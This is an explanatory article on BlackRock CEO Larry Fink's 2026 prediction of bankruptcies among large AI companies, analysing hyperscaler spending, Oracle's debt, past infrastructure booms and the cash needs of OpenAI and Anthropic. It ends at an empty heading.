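# Larry Fink's prediction of bankruptcies among large AI companies, and his warning about AI and the wealth gap

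## What Larry Fink said, and what would count as a bankruptcy of a large AI company

Larry Fink is the chairman and chief executive of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, which invests money for pension funds, insurers, governments and individual savers. Fink founded the firm in 1988, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). In a CNBC interview transcribed in BlackRock's *Q4 Earnings* (2026), he said the firm managed about $14 trillion at the end of 2025.

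On March 11, 2026, Fink said he was sure that "one or two bankruptcies" would come, which reporters took to be about large AI companies. On March 23, in his annual letter to BlackRock's shareholders, he warned that AI could widen the wealth gap. Both statements concern the AI build-out (the worldwide construction of data centers, power supply and chip capacity), and in both he wanted it to go faster.

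Fink's letter of March 23 is mainly about where the money for large national projects should come from. He argued that governments have too much debt to pay for AI, energy and defense by themselves. *BlackRock CEO on paying for ‘America First’* (Hoffman, 2026) quotes his view that more of the capital should come "from domestic investors". As part of that argument, he warned of a "real risk" that the gains from AI would go mostly to the fairly small number of people who are directly invested, according to *BlackRock chief warns AI risks widening wealth inequality* (Dorrell, 2026) in *The Times*. His remedy was to bring more people into the capital markets. In an April interview, transcribed in BlackRock's *Q1*, he summed up the letter as a call to "grow with your country" and said that 40% of Americans have no money in financial markets.

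### The remark at the Washington summit

Fink made his prediction at a one-day infrastructure summit in Washington, which BlackRock and its unit Global Infrastructure Partners hosted in partnership with the news outlet Semafor, according to BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026). The summit was meant to get more infrastructure built. A month earlier, BlackRock had warned that data centers' capital and labor needs were becoming a "stubborn" bottleneck, according to Witkowski's *CEOs, lawmakers look to tackle infrastructure ‘bottlenecks’* (2026). Liz Hoffman, Semafor's business and finance editor, interviewed Fink on stage. She wrote in her Semafor column that the interview was about the shortage of skilled labor, so the bankruptcies seem to have come up incidentally.

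The earliest account, Semafor's *BlackRock CEO Fink predicts AI ‘bankruptcies’* (2026), appeared the following day. It quotes Fink as saying "I am sure we'll have one or two bankruptcies" and then, "We're going to have some huge successes and a couple failures… That's capitalism!" He was more worried about the United States "losing to China" than about companies spending too much. He also described a conversation with the chief executive, whom he did not name, of a hyperscaler, one of the few cloud and internet companies that build data centers on the largest scale. The executive conceded that the company might be overinvesting in the short run, but added, "I can't be third."

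Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *BlackRock's Larry Fink predicts AI bankruptcies*, a *Fortune* article of March 13, quotes more of Fink's remarks. After mentioning successes and failures, he added, "OK. I'm good with that." He thought that the companies might build too much for a while and that "long-term demand will catch up". Semafor places "That's capitalism" after the mention of successes and failures, while *Fortune* places it before. Semafor linked to a video of the whole conversation, which can be used to check the order. BlackRock's own page about the summit quotes twelve other speakers but omits Fink's remarks, including the one about bankruptcies.

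Reporters supplied some of the best-known wording. The phrase "among large AI companies" is Semafor's, and appears outside the quotation marks in its report. It may be a fair summary of what Hoffman had asked Fink, but much of the prediction's interest depends on the word "large". *Fortune* strengthened the claim by writing that "at least" one or two bankruptcies were "inevitable". Fink had said he was sure, but had given no minimum.

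A more serious error is to attribute to Fink a comment that Semafor made about the race between the hyperscalers. Semafor wrote that someone has to finish third, fourth and fifth, and that these companies have raised equity and debt that is "now oozing through the financial system". Cross Entropy, a website about the AI business, attributed both remarks to Fink and then tried to work out which companies he meant, naming Oracle and CoreWeave among others. This reverses his meaning, because Semafor paraphrased Fink as saying that the trailing companies' advertising and other businesses had healthy enough margins to keep shareholders happy.

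The prediction was not new in March. In the January CNBC interview, Fink denied that there was a bubble but expected "some classic bankruptcies and some extraordinary winners". At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, he again denied a bubble and then spoke of "some big failures", as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. *Larry Fink Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns* (Jain, 2026) quotes him telling the Indian industrialist Mukesh Ambani, in a conversation before the summit, "That's not failure, that's capitalism". By May he was saying that AI had "the opposite" of a bubble, because power, chips, memory and computing capacity were all short (Milken Institute, *A Conversation with BlackRock CEO Larry Fink*, 2026). The March remark therefore repeated a caveat that Fink had been attaching to an optimistic forecast for months, this time with a number, and should not be read as a sudden alarm.

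### What he left open

In the published quotations, Fink did not name a company, set a date or say how big a company had to be to count as large. The missing date matters most for checking his prediction, because without a deadline it can never be proved wrong.

Fink's remark about healthy margins suggests that he did not expect the failures to be among the hyperscalers. So does the January interview, where he contrasted the "classic bankruptcies" with the hyperscalers, which were signing leases of 15 to 20 years with BlackRock and "can afford to build now". *Fortune* also reports that he joked that their return on equity (profit as a share of the money shareholders have put in and left in the business) was better than his own.

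One passage fits this reading less well. Fink praised the competition among "five hyperscalers, six hyperscalers, and a new entrant", which he did not name, to have the best model. If he meant only those six or seven companies, then one or two of them would have to go bankrupt, most likely the entrant, which presumably has no older, profitable business to support it. The more natural reading is that he was thinking of the whole industry and expected the failures to be among companies without such a business.

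### Three kinds of AI company

Whether a company has that protection depends on how it earns and raises money. Hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had large profits from advertising, software and cloud services before the AI boom, and for years they could pay for their data centers out of those profits. Fink said in May that they had rarely needed to borrow until recently. One of them would go bankrupt only if its AI spending exceeded what its older businesses could support. Oracle, which *Fortune* counts in the group, borrows more heavily than the rest.

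Model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly make and sell AI models. Their largest need is compute, the processing power used to train and run the models, and they must often reserve it years before they know how much they will sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at the same Washington summit that "you have to commit so far in advance". If a developer's sales fall behind its commitments, it has to find new investors, possibly at a bad time.

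Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, whose main business is renting out AI chips. They usually buy the chips with borrowed money and repay the loans from the rent. This works as long as customers keep paying enough and lenders are willing to refinance the loans.

The categories overlap somewhat, since Alphabet both develops models and rents out chips. They are still useful because companies can run out of money for different reasons depending on whether they are funded by profits, investors or lenders.

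### How a company runs out of money

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a company gets from its operations minus its capital expenditure. Suppose a company has $10 billion left from its customers' payments after wages, electricity and other running costs, and spends $14 billion on data centers in the same year. Its free cash flow is minus $4 billion, but it can still report a healthy profit. If the data centers and their chips last five years on average, its accountants will charge only a fifth of the cost, $2.8 billion, against this year's earnings, leaving $7.2 billion before interest and tax. So the investment bank Evercore ISI could call negative cash flow at the big technology companies a "red flag" for their share prices, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, without calling the companies unprofitable.

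The missing $4 billion has to come from savings, equity or debt. A company funded by equity sells shares in itself and does not have to repay the buyers, so it can lose money for years and is in danger only when its cash is nearly gone and nobody will buy more shares. Debt requires interest and repayment on fixed dates, so a company that relies on it can fail even while growing fast, if a large loan falls due and no lender will refinance it (make a new loan to pay off the old one).

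A company is cash-flow insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, and balance-sheet insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. A neocloud with $8 billion of chips and $5 billion of debt is balance-sheet solvent, but it is cash-flow insolvent if a $1 billion payment is due on Friday and it has $200 million in the bank.

Bankruptcy is a legal proceeding that starts only when someone files for it, so a company can be insolvent without being in bankruptcy. In the United States, a large company usually files under Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating under court protection while it reorganizes or sells its assets. The filing stops most creditors from collecting what they are owed, and the managers normally stay in charge while they negotiate. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's assets and the business ends. A company can also file for Chapter 11 before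 it runs out of money, and some do so to escape contracts they can no longer afford.

A company can go bust in the loose sense without going bankrupt. Its shares can lose 90% of their value while it keeps paying every bill, which hurts shareholders but may not affect lenders. A stronger company can buy a failing one shortly before it defaults, or hire its staff and license its technology, leaving a shell behind. Lenders can privately agree to wait longer for repayment or to accept less. A start-up can pay its last invoices and close without involving a court. Developers often put each data center into a separate legal entity with its own loans, and that entity can go bankrupt while the company behind it keeps operating.

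### A strict test and a loose one

These distinctions make Fink's remark testable against events. He did not define its terms, so any test involves some choices, and the table sets out a narrow test and a generous one.

| | Strict test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The company itself enters Chapter 11, Chapter 7 or a similar court procedure abroad | The same, or the company defaults on its debt, gets lenders to accept less than it owes, sells itself in a rescue, or closes |
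| Kind of company | Hyperscaler, model developer or neocloud | Any company whose main business is AI |
| Size at its peak, counting equity and debt | At least $10 billion | At least $1 billion |
| Period | March 11, 2026 to March 2031 | The same |

The size limits are the most debatable part. Fink said in May that a one-gigawatt data center, the scale at which hyperscalers now build, costs $50 billion to $75 billion. A company worth less than $10 billion could not pay for a fifth of one, so it is hard to call it large in that context. But start-ups are customarily considered big at a billion dollars, and a newspaper would probably call a company of that size a large AI company if it collapsed.

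The five-year period is based on Fink's remarks. He said in January that the hyperscalers might misjudge demand "for a quarter or even a couple of years", but he did not think they would misjudge it over five. A shakeout caused by building too early should therefore show up within about five years. A fall in share prices, however steep, does not count under either test, nor does the bankruptcy of a single data center's legal entity while its parent company survives.

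Passing the strict test would be more informative than passing the loose one. In a boom this well funded, some billion-dollar start-up will almost certainly close or sell itself cheaply within five years, so Fink would pass the loose test even if he had no special insight into AI. A strict pass would be most informative if only one or two companies went bankrupt, since ten such bankruptcies would mean that he had badly underestimated the trouble. By early December 2026, fewer than nine of the sixty months had passed. A qualifying bankruptcy in that time would be enough to confirm his prediction, while the lack of one would be only weak evidence against it.

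## Why the largest technology companies keep spending, and whether they can afford it

The chief executive who told Fink "I can't be third" had also admitted that the company might be building too much. These remarks are consistent, because a company that expects the industry to overbuild, and expects to earn less as a result, can still be right to build if it would lose more by holding back alone.

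### The race not to be third

In this illustrative example, two cloud companies, A and B, each choose between a modest building program for $20 billion and a large one for $50 billion. Over the following decade, the two will earn a total of $160 billion from customers after running costs, however much they build. If A and B build equally, each gets half. If only one builds large, it gets $130 billion because it has the capacity and the better models that customers want, and the other gets $30 billion. The table shows the resulting profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

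| | B builds modestly | B builds large |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds modestly** | 60, 60 | 10, 80 |
| **A builds large** | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

If company B builds modestly, company A earns $80 billion by building large and $60 billion by building modestly. If B builds large, A earns $30 billion by building large and $10 billion by building modestly. So A should build large whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Neither has misjudged demand, but both build large and earn $30 billion each, half of what they would have earned if both had built modestly. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

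The result depends on extra capacity winning customers from the rival. Building large costs an extra $30 billion and brings in an extra $50 billion in revenue. If it brought in only an extra $20 billion, A would earn more by building modestly in both columns, and the race would stop. The race would also stop if the companies expected a much smaller market, of less than $96 billion in total customer spending, with the same percentage split.

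The example also assumes that building more does not make the market bigger. If two large programs raised customers' spending to $240 billion, each company would earn $70 billion, more than it would with restraint, and neither would have overbuilt. Amazon sees its own position in roughly this way. It told investors in October that its cloud unit, AWS, could reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue in five to ten years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but that waiting would mean missing the opportunity.

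A and B would both gain from agreeing to build modestly, but competition law forbids such an agreement. Rivals who compete year after year can sometimes hold back without one, because each can see what the other is spending and respond. Holding back is harder with five or six companies than with two, and harder still if a company that falls a year behind in AI cannot catch up.

The hyperscalers would build heavily whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma or a growing market, so it is hard to tell which from their spending alone. Fink's anecdote suggests that at least one chief executive saw the situation as a prisoner's dilemma to some extent, but it is a secondhand remark from one unnamed person.

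A race doesn't necessarily bankrupt anyone either, since every outcome in the table is a profit. But if A and B both build large and customers spend only $60 billion, each loses $20 billion. A company with a profitable older business can absorb that loss, while one that has borrowed the $50 billion may not survive it.

### How much they spend, and where the money comes from

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that when Fink spoke, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had just invested $380 billion in a year, and Evercore ISI expected them to invest $650 billion over the next twelve months. By Fitzgerald's count, their capital expenditure was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Their guidance for the full year totals $720 billion to $740 billion, which is above Evercore ISI's forecast.

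| | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | Minus $42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Minus $9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | Positive in the quarter |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Negative in the quarter |

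The total for 2026 is slightly lower because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion. It did so because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the companies' combined spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars.

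The four companies' combined free cash flow has shrunk accordingly, from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Most of the fall came in the last three months. Amazon's free cash flow went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, Chittum reports. If the four spend a trillion dollars in 2027, their cash from operations will have to rise by at least about $200 billion to keep their combined free cash flow above zero. That could happen only if the new data centers start earning money quickly.

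Borrowing covers part of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025 when Bank of America published a note on November 17, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years (Fortune, 2025). The full-year total would be slightly higher. Estimates for the same five companies in 2026 run from $228 billion to $296 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). That is roughly twice the 2025 figure and eight to ten times the earlier average. By August, investors had begun to withdraw more of their initial orders for new bonds, but the sales continued, according to 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

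The companies have also made spending commitments that do not yet appear on their balance sheets as debt. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report put these commitments at about $3 trillion for seven companies. More than $1 trillion of this is leases that have not started, and the rest is guarantees and contracts, EconoTimes reports. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations. These sums are spread over many years and most will pay for equipment that earns money, so they should not simply be added to debt. But they make it harder to cut spending if demand disappoints, because a company may have to pay for chips it has already signed for.

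Even so, four of the five companies started from a very strong position. Hyperscalers' liabilities were 48% of their assets in the third quarter of 2025, compared with just under 80% for the average large US company, according to Quartz (2026). Even after borrowing billions, some of them will owe only 0.4 to 0.7 times their annual earnings, while the average for US investment-grade companies is close to three. Ma (2026), in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*, reported that in February the Federal Reserve's staff economists were not much worried about technology companies' debt. Much of the 2026 borrowing came after these assessments, but Microsoft or Alphabet would have to keep borrowing at this pace for several more years to get near the average.

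Alphabet's quarterly results show how far the company is from financial trouble. Its operations brought in about $42 billion in three months, even after it had paid a European fine and bought inventory for its chip sales. Capital expenditure of $51.4 billion brought free cash flow to minus $9.1 billion, but Alphabet could make it positive again by cutting that spending by a fifth. Its shares still fell almost 13% after the results, wiping out about $500 billion of market value, partly because its search business was growing more slowly.

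### Oracle, the hardest case

Oracle sold database software for decades and now builds very large data centers for OpenAI and others. Like the other hyperscalers, it has an older, profitable business, but Oracle's is much smaller relative to what it is building.

In the quarter that ended in August 2026, Oracle made a net profit of $4.68 billion, 60% more than a year earlier, on revenue of $19.35 billion, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)AI豪赌迎来回报* (2026). Its capital expenditure that quarter was $28.5 billion, and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

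Little of that spending has reduced Oracle's profit yet. If the equipment lasts six years on average, as Alphabet assumes for its servers, the $28.5 billion lowers profit by only about $1.2 billion a quarter. But each new quarter of spending at the same rate adds another charge of that size, and after six years the charges would total $28.5 billion a quarter. Oracle's profits can last only if its revenue grows enough to cover them.

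Oracle could cover the $5.4 billion shortfall from savings or borrowing, so it was not insolvent. But the figure makes its position look somewhat better than it was. For the shortfall to be that small, Oracle's operations must have brought in about $23 billion, which is more than its revenue. A company can collect more than it has earned if customers pay in advance or if it delays paying its suppliers. *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's call with analysts by 龙, reports that Clay Magouyrk, one of the company's two chief executives, said customers were paying ahead or supplying their own hardware under the newest contracts. Advance payments carry much less risk than a bond, but Oracle will have to deliver the compute later without being paid again.

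Oracle expects capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion in the financial year to May 2027, and expects to pay no more than $70 billion of that itself. It also expects revenue of at least $90 billion, so its data centers and chips will cost about as much as it takes in from all its customers. According to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), Oracle has $135 billion of debt and has signed a further $300 billion of leases and equipment contracts.

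Oracle's defense is its order book of $664 billion in contracted sales, about half of which it expects to turn into revenue within three years. But about 45% of the total, or roughly $300 billion, depends on OpenAI, which is still losing money. Dubitsky argues that OpenAI is "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating", meaning that Oracle borrows at rates OpenAI could not get and then supplies OpenAI with compute. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders and landlords.

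If OpenAI failed, Oracle could try to rent the capacity to someone else. Last quarter, Oracle reportedly renewed or resold all the GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) whose contracts had expired, at prices 20% higher, even though most were at least four years old. That is strong evidence of a shortage, but weaker evidence about what would happen after an OpenAI failure, because the largest buyer of compute would have left the market and put a great deal of capacity back on it at once.

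Rating agencies and bond investors have become steadily less confident. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one notch above junk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Moody's rated it one notch higher that month, with a negative outlook. A downgrade to junk would force funds that may hold only investment-grade bonds to sell Oracle's, and Oracle would pay more for new loans when it needs many of them, though it would not be in default. Morgan Stanley analyst Lindsay Tyler wrote in July that such a downgrade was not imminent, according to 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”* (2026).

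The price of insuring Oracle's debt has risen much faster than the company's credit rating has fallen. Investors insure the debt with credit default swaps, which pay out if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the yearly premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Five-year insurance on Oracle cost under 60 basis points in November 2025, 203 in July 2026 and about 300 in mid-November. On December 4 it reached a record 384.87, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs about $385,000 a year.

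The premium can be converted into a rough probability of default. Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, so an insurer loses the other 60. At a premium of 3.85%, the insurer breaks even if the yearly chance of default is 3.85 divided by 0.6, or 6.4%. That comes to a little over a quarter over five years, compared with about 16% at July's price. Both figures are too high as forecasts, because insurers also want to be paid for taking the risk and some buyers use Oracle as a convenient way to bet against AI in general, so the change between the two figures is more informative than their level.

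Dubitsky thinks the rating should be six notches lower. He calculates that Oracle's debt is 9.3 times its earnings, whereas about three times would justify an investment-grade rating. He has been predicting a fall to junk since December 2025, and the July downgrade supports him so far. Still, Oracle can afford its present debt. Its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on December 4. Even if it had to refinance all $135 billion at that rate, the interest would be about $11 billion a year, less than half of its operating profit at the latest quarter's pace. The danger is the construction it has promised but not yet paid for. Oracle could go bankrupt within Fink's five years, but probably only if OpenAI failed to pay and lenders also refused further loans.

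### Demand caught up before, and builders still failed

Fink responded to the worry about overbuilding by saying that "long-term demand will catch up". History supports him on demand, but according to *Google, Meta and the AI 'hyperscalers'* (Gerut, 2026), almost every great spending boom of the past 200 years has also ended in bankruptcies.

American railroads expanded their track from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to about 70,000 in 1873, mostly with borrowed money. Many lines ran through country where few people lived, so the builders were counting on settlers and freight to follow. In 1873 the bond market froze, and about a quarter of the country's 364 railroads went bankrupt. Construction then resumed. After another panic in 1893, the courts took control of railroads with about 40,000 miles of track, more than a fifth of the network.

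The demand did come. Rail freight grew from about 76 billion ton-miles (one ton moved one mile) in 1890 to 142 billion in 1900 and 255 billion in 1910. Most of the bankrupt lines kept running under court supervision and carried much of that freight. But their original shareholders often got little or nothing, and many bondholders had to accept new securities worth less than the old ones.

The telecom boom was faster, with US telecom companies' capital expenditure peaking at about $120 billion in 2000. They had financed much of it with high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because their issuers are rated below investment grade. Telecom companies' share of that market rose from about 15% in 1997 to nearly half in 2000. Many of them based their plans on a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would have multiplied it by more than 150 in two years. Traffic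 was actually doubling about once a year, so it grew fourfold in two years.

Growth of 100% a year is extraordinary in almost any industry, but most of the new fiber still went unused. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July with $107 billion of assets, then the largest bankruptcy in American history, although accounting fraud contributed to its collapse. A Singapore company later bought 61.5% of the reorganized Global Crossing for $250 million. The network was as useful as before, and the new owners did not have to earn back what it had cost to build.

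A builder can therefore be right about demand and still fail, because interest accumulates while it waits for customers. If it borrows at 8% and its customers arrive three years late, it owes about 26% more than at the start, and a rival that bought its own network out of bankruptcy can undercut it. Fink's predictions of bankruptcies and of demand catching up fit both episodes well, but dozens of companies failed each time, so his "one or two" would be an unusually mild outcome.

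### Is AI investment a bubble?

A "bubble" could mean that investors are paying too much for AI companies' shares, or that the companies are building more capacity than customers will pay for. Fink was mainly denying the second when he pointed to shortages of chips, power and compute. Shares can be overpriced even when every data center is full. The Federal Reserve found in November that share prices were high relative to earnings, partly because of enthusiasm for AI, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of its report.

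AI capacity looks much better used than telecom capacity was. Oracle reported that customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs last quarter, whereas much of the fiber in 2001 had never carried traffic. Google Cloud's sales grew 103% in a year, and AWS took in $46 billion in three months (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48%. *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (钛媒体, 2026) reports that cloud companies have orders running into 2028. Today's builders can often borrow against signed contracts instead of the forecasts that telecom builders borrowed against.

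The largest builders are also richer than their predecessors. They could finance much of the boom from their own cash, which according to the Federal Reserve limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026. But in the same report, the Federal Reserve expects the pace of investment to overtake that of the telecom boom soon, and borrowing now funds a larger share of it. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, pointed out in December 2025 that big technology companies were selling more bonds than in the late 1990s, even after adjusting for inflation. According to Fortune (2025), he did not think the borrowing alone would bring the companies down, but he expected it to become a problem quickly if AI fell short of investors' hopes.

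High use today is also limited reassurance, because the companies are building for a much larger market. Haranas reports that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, less than the $210 billion that four companies spent on capital expenditure. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the equipment will generate revenue for years and also serves advertising and search, but sales still have to keep growing very fast to justify the spending. Some of the contracts used to justify the construction come from model developers that can pay only while investors keep funding them. Such a contract is more reliable than a sales forecast, but not by as much as the size of the order books suggests.

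Chips age quickly, which is the best reason to expect a worse outcome than in the earlier booms. A railroad line or a fiber cable can remain usable for many years before customers arrive. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years and its data centers 7 to 40, and the equipment made up about 65% of its latest spending on technical infrastructure. A two-year delay in demand would use up a third of a server's working life, but only a fifteenth of a 30-year cable's. Someone who buys a data center out of bankruptcy gets the building and the power connection, but may have to replace the chips. Oracle's success in renting out old GPUs suggests that six years may be too pessimistic while compute is scarce. But if demand fell short, customers could choose newer, more efficient chips, and the old ones would lose value fastest when their owners most needed the rental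 income.

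## How model developers depend on new capital

OpenAI and Anthropic will fill many of the data centers now under construction. They have no older business to support them, so they need money from investors whenever customers' payments don't cover their costs. If investors withheld new money for a year, a model developer could fail even while its sales were growing.

### A developer's accounts, line by line

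Revenue comes from subscriptions and from usage. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly price for a chatbot, while a business that builds on the models usually pays by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Usage fees from businesses made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. (An S-1 is the document that a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public.)

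Every request to a model occupies chips and uses electricity, so the cost of serving customers rises with use, whereas one more user of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing. Training is a separate and larger expense, because the developer runs many thousands of chips for months to produce the next model and pays for all of it before the model earns anything.

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 show the relative sizes of its revenue, compute costs and operating loss. Kahn gives the revenue and compute figures, and Rijo (2026) gives the operating loss in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Staff, sales and other expenses make up the rest of its costs.

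| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Compute for serving customers | −2.4 |
| Compute for research and training | −9.7 |
| Staff, sales and everything else | −4.9 |
| Operating loss | −0.7 |

Serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, and research compute took 60 cents. A developer that trained less would probably lose its customers within a year or so to a rival that had kept training. This makes research compute closer to a running cost than to an optional investment, though optimists conclude that a developer could become very profitable at any time by training less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own AI research.

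The operating loss is also a poor measure of cash flow. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the same six months at positive $3.9 billion, despite a net loss of $80.7 billion. Almost all of that net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the noteholders, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

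### Paying for compute years ahead

BlackRock quotes Altman complaining that developers "have to commit so far in advance". They have to because a data center takes years to build and connect to the grid, and its owner usually wants a signed customer before borrowing the money.

A developer can wait and rent at short notice instead, but it will pay more. Anthropic did this in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute that "costs significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, Rijo reports. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. If the short-term compute had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have broken even.

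Anthropic has responded by signing more long contracts. By early November, its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and spread over roughly two decades. Google's cloud business accounts for $121.3 billion of that. The total is more than 80 times Anthropic's outstanding contracted sales. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, according to Kahn.

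Some of the commitments can be cancelled early. *Meet the Father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investment firm inter.capital, reports that the company rents computing clusters from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in all. But either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion at any time. Kahn reports, however, that Anthropic must pay much of its cloud bill even if its customers use little.

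### Runway

A company's runway is the time until its cash runs out. It equals the company's cash divided by its monthly cash burn, which is how much more cash it spends than it takes in each month. A company with $12 billion that burns $500 million a month has a runway of 24 months.

The calculation assumes a constant burn, which long compute contracts make unlikely. Suppose this company takes in $800 million a month, pays $300 million for staff and other costs, and has a contract for $1 billion of compute a month, rising to $1.5 billion in the second year. It signed the contract expecting revenue to double by then. For simplicity, revenue changes only at the start of the second year, when $6 billion of the cash is left.

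| Second year, per month | Revenue doubles, as planned | Revenue grows 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Compute contract | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Other costs | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Cash burn | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Runway from $6 billion | 30 months | 7.5 months |

Growth of 25%, which would be good for most companies, cuts this company's remaining runway by three quarters, mainly because its compute contract is fixed. If it could cut its compute spending in proportion to the missing revenue, to about $940 million a month, the $6 billion would last 25 months. Instead, it has to find new investors within seven months, just after missing its plan.

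### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The journalist Ed Zitron, who obtained the audited accounts for 2025, reports a larger loss of about $38.5 billion in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The $21 billion figure is the operating loss, or $13 billion in revenue minus $34 billion in spending, so the other $17.5 billion or so must come from charges outside OpenAI's operations.

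OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss still grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, because costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay gives the $13.5 billion loss that other outlets report. For each dollar of revenue, the adjusted loss fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

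OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% above an earlier projection. At the 2026 rate of $3.75 billion a month, each additional $10 billion from investors would last less than three months.

OpenAI does not regularly publish its cash balance, so outsiders can only estimate how long its money will last. In March 2026 it announced that investors had committed $122 billion, though it would not receive all of this at once. The full sum would cover about 32 months of cash burn at this year's rate, or until late 2028. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to run out of money soon unless its burn rises much further or some of the committed money doesn't arrive.

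OpenAI's compute plans could raise its cash burn. The company told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The same presentation projected a total cash burn of $278 billion, less than in the earlier plan but more than twice what investors committed in March. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), a weaker source, says that OpenAI has already committed to $750 billion through 2030. If that is right, OpenAI has little room to scale back, because contracts are harder to cut than plans.

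Raising the money has become harder. OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It has since put off the listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In late October it lowered its target for that round from about $30 billion to at most $20 billion. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that some investors reduced the amounts they had offered and that about $11 billion was secure. Even the full $20 billion would last OpenAI little more than five months.

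### Anthropic

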